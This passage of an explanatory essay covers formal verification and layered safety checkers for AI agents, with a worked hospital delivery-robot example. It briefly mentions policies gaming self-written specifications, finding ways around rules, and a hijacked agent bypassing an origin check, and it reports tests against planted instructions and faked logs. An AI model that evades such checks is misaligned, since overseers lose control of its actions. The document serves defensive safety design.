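If the probability for each of the three layers is 0.99, the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.97. This bound doesn't require the layers to be independent, but the three probabilities still apply to only one policy.

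A designer can also limit the number of tries. If an agent has to stop for inspection after five refusals, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a bad action gets through before then is 4.9%. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. A hundred copies with five tries each have 500 tries, which brings the probability back to 99%.

### How much of the world a model can cover

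Most of the public argument about guarantees for advanced AI concerns the environment model. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a mathematical model of the environment, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks only its outputs.

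*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest claims for such methods. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". The first claim is true, but a proof of impossibility applies only to the model it was proved in. If that model leaves out something the policy can use, an action that was proved impossible may still be possible in the world.

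Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which is that there are gaps between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Andrew Dickson objected that advocates expect proofs to guarantee that complex software operating in the physical world will never fail.

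#### Putting the model's errors into the guarantee

In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe pointed out that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification may itself include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

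$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this is 99% for 100 steps and 37% for 10,000. Deploying the system for short periods and verifying it again after each one reduces the total risk only if the new verification would detect that the model has gone wrong. Otherwise, a hundred periods of 100 steps have the same total risk as one period of 10,000.

The larger difficulty is that $\epsilon$ can depend on the policy. A model of traffic may be accurate on ordinary roads and poor on flooded ones. If an engineer estimates $\epsilon$ from a policy that avoids floods, the estimate doesn't apply to a policy that drives through them. The bound is policy-independent only if $\epsilon$ holds for every action a policy could take in every state it could reach.

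#### Models that are loose but true

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, gives a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true, but the claims can be vague. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows everything that can happen and usually more.

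This can work even when people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system for all of them. Wan and colleagues describe a simulated experiment, using recorded human movements, in which a robot arm may move only if it can stop completely before a person could come within its range. The method needs a limit on how quickly people can move, which the robot's policy can't change, but it doesn't need to predict what they will choose to do.

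Allowing for a wider set of possible behaviours makes the checker block more actions. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. For a chatbot, the model would have to allow for everything a reader might do after a message, which includes nearly everything people do, so the checker would block almost every message. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for the method and excludes chatbots. Suitable uses include electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann also excludes AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles, since it could act outside any model that people had verified.

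Hatfield-Dodds replied that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible for safety properties that matter. The robot arm is a counterexample in a narrow setting, but nobody has a comparable approximation for how an agent's actions affect an economy.

#### Proving something narrower

The two sides also disagreed about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which is far beyond current biology. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had assumed a list of safe sequences approved by, for example, a biosafety board. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list.

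This replaces a rule that no program can check with a stricter one that a program can check. The proof no longer needs a model of the human body, and it still holds with a more capable policy behind the machine, provided the policy has no influence over the list. People still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the machine will refuse harmless ones that nobody has reviewed.

Ammann applies the same idea to the content of an answer. Even when a checker proves that a solution is correct, the AI may have chosen it from many correct ones, and that choice can have effects of its own. If a task has 1,024 valid solutions, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann therefore suggests also verifying that no other solution meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For example, a designer could ask for the cheapest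 delivery route and add a fixed rule for ties. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would fit this restriction, and the essay gives no estimate.

#### Whether danger implies a good model

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. They reason that if the world is predictable enough for that, it should be possible to build models accurate enough to check the plans.

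This is a stronger reason to think an accurate model exists than to think a checker could use it. The policy's knowledge may be spread over billions of weights, in a form that nobody can audit and the designer has no reason to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves rank a trained black-box simulator well below a causal model that experts have fully audited, and accept that modelling human behaviour may require giving up either accuracy or clarity. A policy also needs to predict only the effects of the plan it has chosen, whereas a checker needs a model that is sound for every plan it might receive.

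Their reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world is stronger, because an explicit model at least lets other people examine those assumptions. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch to a backup controller when they differ. The guarantee is conditional, and a monitor tests whether the condition still holds, which answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The test is incomplete because some errors, such as the water gauge reading low, produce observations that fit the model.

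Hatfield-Dodds's most persuasive complaint is that advocates cite well-understood closed domains to show that the method is feasible, but urgent risks from general AI to show that it is important. The best-known programme in the field has since moved towards the closed domains. ARIA, a British government research agency, started Safeguarded AI in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely and makes cybersecurity the first application.

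Cybersecurity also has the best evidence. The plan cites an American military research programme in which verified software components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Engineers write both the software and much of its environment, so a designer can expect strong guarantees about which commands leave an agent, but much weaker ones about what those commands eventually do to people and markets.

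### What cheaper proof changes

Until recently, most projects didn't use formal methods because writing proofs took too much work. AI is reducing that work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for proving mathematical statements in a formal language, rose from 26% to 63% in a single year. Proof effort has also scaled poorly with system size, but in its 2026 plan, ARIA expects AI tools to change that.

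Rapid progress in AI led ARIA to cancel its plan to spend £18 million on specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, so it moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models.

Easier proofs should allow larger checkers. Anderson's reference monitor had to be small because people had to verify it. If AI can easily write long proofs, engineers can also try to prove that more of the software around the checker is correct. Agenra's designers, for example, had to assume that the Python code carrying calls to their verified core was correct. A proof about that code would remove the assumption. Such proofs help most with the requirements that every effect pass through the checker and that the policy be unable to change the checker,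 because both depend largely on the software.

AI agents help much less with the rule and the environment model than with proofs. A benchmark problem in mathematics comes with an agreed formal statement to prove, but "do not proactively offer compensation" has none, and no proof can show that a formal version means what the airline wanted. Suppose a project needs 80 days for proofs and 20 for the specification and the model. If agents cut the proofs to one day, the project still takes 21 days, 20 of them on the specification and model. In the 2026 plan, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof scales up, so people will have to audit these most carefully.

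Making proofs easier to produce also changes what a policy can learn to exploit. ARIA argues that a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true as long as the policy doesn't choose the statement to be proved. If the policy writes both the specification and the proof, training can favour specifications that are easy to satisfy, so the designer should also check any specification the policy writes.

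The same tools can help with that check by letting people question a specification. In Meijer's task of deleting two files, the specification required only that both be gone. A reviewer could use a prover to try to show that every other file remains. The attempt would fail, and the counterexample would be a plan that deletes more than the user wanted. When each such question takes minutes instead of weeks, a reviewer can ask hundreds, although someone or something still has to think of them. Ammann's plan includes tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, which could suggest questions the reviewer missed.

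Finally, an operator who receives a proof from someone else has to know that it describes the program in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. For software, the operator can rebuild the program from the verified source and compare the result with the deployed copy, repeating the check after every update. A physical machine is harder to compare with its description, because a valve can wear or a sensor can be replaced without any change to the proof.

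## Placing the checks in one agent, a worked example

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. Staff type requests in ordinary language, such as "morphine to Mrs Lee in room 12 and a blanket to room 14". A language model turns each request into a plan with stops and a route, and a neural network drives the robot. Hospitals already use similar robots, with different limits on what they may carry. Dartmouth Health bars its delivery robots from carrying controlled drugs, which the law restricts because of the risk of misuse. Diligent Robotics (2025) lists narcotics among the items its Moxi robot delivers.

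The hospital sets four requirements:

| Requirement | Where the check sits | Source of its facts | Left to tests or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist approves controlled drugs before they leave | Action filter on the motors | Approval records that only pharmacists can write, barcodes scanned at loading | Whether the pharmacist judged well |
| The drug matches the patient | Action filter on the drawer lock | Prescription database, package barcode, patient's wristband | Whether the package holds what its label states |
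| The robot can always stop before reaching a person | Fallback controller beside the driving network | Its own distance and speed sensors | Whether the sensors detect everyone |
| Replies are courteous | Fixed messages, or a learned judge for free text | The text of the reply | Whether the words suit the occasion |

A plan validator also examines each plan before the robot sets off. It can reject a plan that has no approval step, but it can't ensure on its own that the first two requirements are met, because after the check a pharmacist may withdraw an approval or a patient may change rooms. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends separate gates on plans and on actions for this reason. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adds a gate before planning that screens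 the written command.

If the pharmacist refuses the morphine, the robot should still deliver the blanket. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2026) describes a planner that drops the harmful part of an instruction and completes the rest. On 97 long instructions that mixed harmful and legitimate requests, it carried out no harmful part and completed the legitimate part in 83.5% of cases. These figures are measured rates, not guarantees, because language models check most of the planner's rules.

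### Approval before a controlled drug leaves

For a trip $t$ with the packages $\text{load}(t)$ on board, the rule is

$$\text{leave}(t) \Rightarrow \forall d \in \text{load}(t):\ \text{controlled}(d) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(d,t)$$

This check belongs on the motors. Dartmouth Health's robots open the pharmacy door themselves, but a check on the door command would miss a robot that leaves while a staff member holds the door open. Beyond the pharmacy's threshold, the motor controller turns the wheels only if it has a release for the current trip, and only the checker can issue one.

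The robot is guaranteed not to leave with a controlled drug on its load list unless a pharmacist has approved it, whatever the language model writes and however the network drives. The proof assumes that the load list is complete, that the motor controller can detect the threshold, and that the agent can't write to the approval records. Each approval must also cover only one package and one trip, or the robot could reuse an old approval for a new delivery.

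If a technician puts an unscanned ampoule in a drawer, the load list will be incomplete. The pharmacy's stock count would reveal this only after the robot has left, so the hospital has to test how reliably its staff scan ampoules.

### The right drug for the patient

The language model has to work out who "Mrs Lee" is, and the hospital may have two patients of that name. The checker therefore ignores the model's choice and compares records at the bedside. For a drawer $k$ whose package belongs to order $o$, the rule is

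$$\text{open}(k) \Rightarrow \text{patient}(o) = \text{wristband} \ \wedge\ \text{drug}(o) = \text{barcode}(k) \ \wedge\ \text{due}(o) \ \wedge\ \text{nurse present}$$

Suitable locks exist. Aethon's *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot* unlocks with a PIN and a fingerprint and makes up to four secure deliveries per run. The designer would add the wristband scan.

The drawer then opens only beside a patient who is due that drug, whatever the policy. This assumes that the label is right, that the patient wears the right wristband, and that nothing else can open the lock. An emergency key breaks the last assumption, so each use needs its own record.

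The rule doesn't ensure that the robot does what the nurse asked. If the model picks the wrong Mrs Lee, the robot may bring her a drug she is due anyway, while the other Mrs Lee waits. The nurse still has to give the drug to the right patient once the drawer is open.

### Stopping before reaching a person

The fallback controller checks ten times a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The designer allows for people who walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 metres a second. Let $v$ be the highest speed the robot could reach before the next check, and let $d$ be the distance to the nearest place where a person is or could step into view. With the person's movement added to the earlier braking calculation, the driving network keeps control only if

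$$d > 0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2} + 1.6\,(0.1 + v)$$

At the robot's top speed of 1 metre a second, this distance is 2.36 metres. One metre from a blind corner, the robot may travel at no more than about 0.44 metres a second.

The robot therefore stops before it reaches anyone, however the network drives, if the sensors detect every person and blind corner, the brakes perform as assumed, and nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres a second. For a child running at 3 metres a second, the robot would need 3.9 metres of free space. "Always" in the requirement therefore covers only people who walk, unless the hospital accepts a slower robot. Tests have to cover wet floors, full loads, wheelchairs and people lying on the ground.

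*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified component that stops a nuclear inspection robot when it gets too close to an obstacle, even if the robot's other software is unverified. According to the paper, a full safety argument also needs definitions of safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. A hospital robot that stops in the path of a resuscitation team is not in a safe state, so staff must be able to push it aside by hand.

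### Courteous replies

No program can decide whether a reply is courteous, so the designer can use a stricter rule. The robot may show only messages from a list that staff have approved, with room numbers and times filled in from records:

$$\text{reply} \in \text{Approved messages}$$

The check guarantees that only messages on the approved list appear on the screen, provided every reply passes through it and the agent can't edit the list. An approved message can still be inappropriate. For example, the check would allow "Your delivery has arrived, have a lovely day" to appear beside a patient who has just died.

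If the hospital wants the agent to converse freely, it needs a learned judge and loses the guarantee. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) concludes that the layered filters companies use for this purpose offer mainly empirical assurance. Empirical assurance may be acceptable here, because a rude reply does less harm than a wrong drug, and nurses can rate a sample of replies each month. But a polite, false message that a pharmacist has approved a drug could mislead a nurse, so statements about drugs, approvals and identity should stay on the fixed list.

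### Joining the guarantees

The stopping proof assumes that the brakes reach 1 metre per second squared, which may be false on a ramp. Another layer has to make that assumption true. Engineers describe each layer by an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair $(A, G)$. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) defines a component as meeting its contract if its behaviour satisfies $G$ whenever its inputs satisfy $A$. Two layers fit together when the guarantee of one implies the assumption that the next one needs from it:

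$$G_1 \Rightarrow A_2$$

The delivery robot needs three layers to support its stopping guarantee:

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | The list of corridors with tested floors is up to date | The route uses only those corridors |
| Position filter | The route uses only those corridors, and position readings are accurate | The robot stays in those corridors |
| Fallback controller | The robot is on a tested floor, and its sensors detect people | The robot stops before reaching a person |

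*GARV* (2026) performs the kind of check that the plan validator needs. It tests every route that a plan permits against a safety monitor, and returns either a certificate that holds for its model of the building or a route that breaks the rule. The agent also needs the position filter because the driving network may leave the approved route.

The layers must also use the same definition of a "tested floor". Suppose the list includes floors where the brakes reach only 0.7 metres per second squared. The validator and the fallback controller each meet their own contracts, but at full speed the robot now needs about 3.3 metres to stop, and the controller still allows only 2.36.

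Information must also travel in the other direction. In Bensalem and colleagues' care-robot example, rearranged furniture blocks a delivery point. The layer that controls movement reports this, and the agent makes a new plan, which must also pass the earlier checks.

Bensalem and colleagues also work through the probabilities with illustrative figures. Their three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so their earlier bound puts the chance that all three hold at 0.77 or more. If an assessor can measure each layer on the cases that the earlier layers passed, they can multiply the measured probabilities instead. If the later layers do better on those cases, at 0.94 and 0.96, the result is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$. If worn sensors then reduce the middle layer's 0.90 to 0.75, the lower bound falls from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising both other layers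 to 0.99 increases it only to 0.73.

#### When two layers share a sensor

Suppose the designer adds a second stopping program, and each program misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both programs would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if both read the same laser scanner, and half of each program's misses occur because dark clothing absorbs the beam, both miss about 1 person in 2,000, so the second program only halves the risk. Adding a second sensor that works differently, such as an ultrasonic one, would help more.

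A shared label or rule causes the same problem. If the pharmacy puts the wrong label on a package, the package passes both the approval check and the drawer check. Taheri and colleagues found that when a language model writes a plan checker's rules without verification, the rules can be incomplete or wrong on long tasks.

### What a limit per trip means over a year

A group of hospitals might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm per trip. If its robots make 1,000 trips a day, that is 365,000 a year. With independent trips, the chance of at least one harmful event in a year is

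$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{365{,}000} \approx 0.97$$

and the expected number of events is 3.65. For comparison, Diligent Robotics reports more than 900 pharmacy deliveries a month at its busiest sites, or about 11,000 a year. If each delivery is one trip, the chance at such a site is about 10%. To keep the whole group's chance at 1% a year, the limit would have to be about 1 in 36 million per trip.

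Trials can't establish a limit that low. Showing even a limit of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trips without harm, roughly the number of pharmacy deliveries Diligent Robotics had completed by July 2025. For 1 in 36 million, the group would need about 109 million trips, or 300 years of operation. The group has to rely on the stopping proof and test its assumptions separately, by repeating braking tests and having people walk past the sensors.

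The limit must also cover all kinds of harm together. If collisions and wrong drugs each have their own limit of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of harmful events doubles.

### Signs that a boundary is failing

A proof made before the robot enters service can become irrelevant as floors wear and staff change their habits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that operating data should reveal when the assumptions behind a proof no longer hold. The hospital can watch for four signs:

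| Sign | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour outside the environment model | The robot brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1 | Stop the robot, find the cause, and recalculate before it returns to service |
| A rising rate of blocked actions | Blocks go from 2 a day to 10 after an update | Restore the previous version and read the blocked requests |
| Actions crowding a threshold | The free distance is often just above the limit | Measure the quantities behind the limit again and widen the margin |
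| An effect with no matching check in the log | The drawer lock counts 412 openings, but the log has 411 permissions | Suspend drawer deliveries on every robot until someone finds the other route |

The last sign is the most serious because it means an effect may have bypassed the checker. Detecting it requires a record that neither the agent nor the checker writes, such as a counter inside the lock or the pharmacy's stock count.

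A rising rate of blocks is more ambiguous. If blocks occur independently and average 2 a day, chance alone produces 10 or more in a day about once in 60 years, so a day like that means something has changed. But the cause could be an attack, a worse model or a new ward that the rules don't cover. A falling rate doesn't prove the agent is safe either, because the policy may have learned to obey the rule or found a way around it.

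Crowding can also have an innocent cause. A network trained to deliver quickly will use all the speed the rule allows. Each action is still within the limit, but the robot now spends much of its time where a small error in the limit would matter. Engineers should compare the pattern with the one from before the latest training run.

The response can come in stages. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a nuclear inspection robot classifies radiation as green, amber or red. At red it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. A delivery robot could slow down and notify staff at amber, and stop at red until a person clears it. Depending on the severity of a violation, the rules engine of Grosvenor and colleagues can block the action, lower the proposal's priority, start a fallback or call a person. For nuclear reactors, they propose automatically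 reducing a learned model's authority as its predictions get worse, but they haven't built that part yet.

After an update, the hospital shouldn't have to repeat every test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* sets the goal of re-checking only the contracts that a change affects. A new language model would require new tests of free-text replies, but the proof about the drawer lock would still hold as long as the model's text still can't affect the lock.

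### Results from layered systems

Few studies measure what a symbolic layer adds to a whole system. The clearest figure for GURU, the engineering platform of Grosvenor and colleagues, comes from an earlier study by Grosvenor (2025), in which the system had to divide the air around 312 aircraft shapes into a mesh fine enough for simulation. "Capture" is the share of the aircraft's surface where the mesh met a set standard.

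| Version | Capture | Failed meshes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98% | 2% |
| Without symbolic constraints | 85% | 10% |
| Without learned planning | 80% | 12% |
| Without automated model selection | 75% | 15% |

Removing the symbolic layer lowered the mesh-quality score by 13 points. The 2026 paper once calls this a drop in "compliance", but the score does not measure obedience to safety rules. The learned parts contributed more than the symbolic layer did. The team ran the test on an older mesh generator and has not repeated it on the current one. The result supports adding the constraints to improve mesh quality, but it does not show whether they would constrain a policy that looks for gaps in them.

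Safety results for robots look stronger. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) cites a plan checker that cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%.

Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, tests a layered design called Agent-Lock on a software agent that responds to computer attacks. The design has three stages. It cleans untrusted text in logs and labels its origin, checks each proposed action against company records, and limits sequences of actions. For example, more than three medium-risk actions within a minute go to a person. The central rule blocks any disruptive action on an essential machine, such as one that handles logins:

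$$\text{disruptive}(a) \wedge \text{target}(a) \in \text{Essential} \Rightarrow \text{block}$$

An unknown machine counts as essential. The proof assumes that the list of essential machines is correct, that tools do only what is listed in their descriptions, and that an attacker can alter one log record per decision but not the list or the checker. The one-record limit is unnecessary because the rule does not use the logs.

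Addington ran 50 invented incidents five times each:

| Measure | No checks | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on real threats (20 cases) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on harmless anomalies (15 cases) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on planted instructions and faked logs (15 cases) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid actions and added 54 milliseconds per check. It had zero violations in 15 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. The experiments covered only the check on proposed actions, so they provide no evidence about the limits on sequences.

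In a further test, none of 10 planted instructions succeeded when the agent checked the origin of the facts, compared with 8 when it didn't. The 8 in 10 is hard to reconcile with the 18% in the table for a version that checked only the format, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The published sample code also falls short of the design. The theorem covers changes to user accounts and access rules, but the sample rule blocks only shutting down or isolating a machine. The origin check reads the source's name from a field the agent fills in, so a hijacked agent could name a trusted source. The checker could prevent this by looking up the cited log record itself, as the delivery robot's lock does when it scans the wristband instead of accepting the model's choice of patient.
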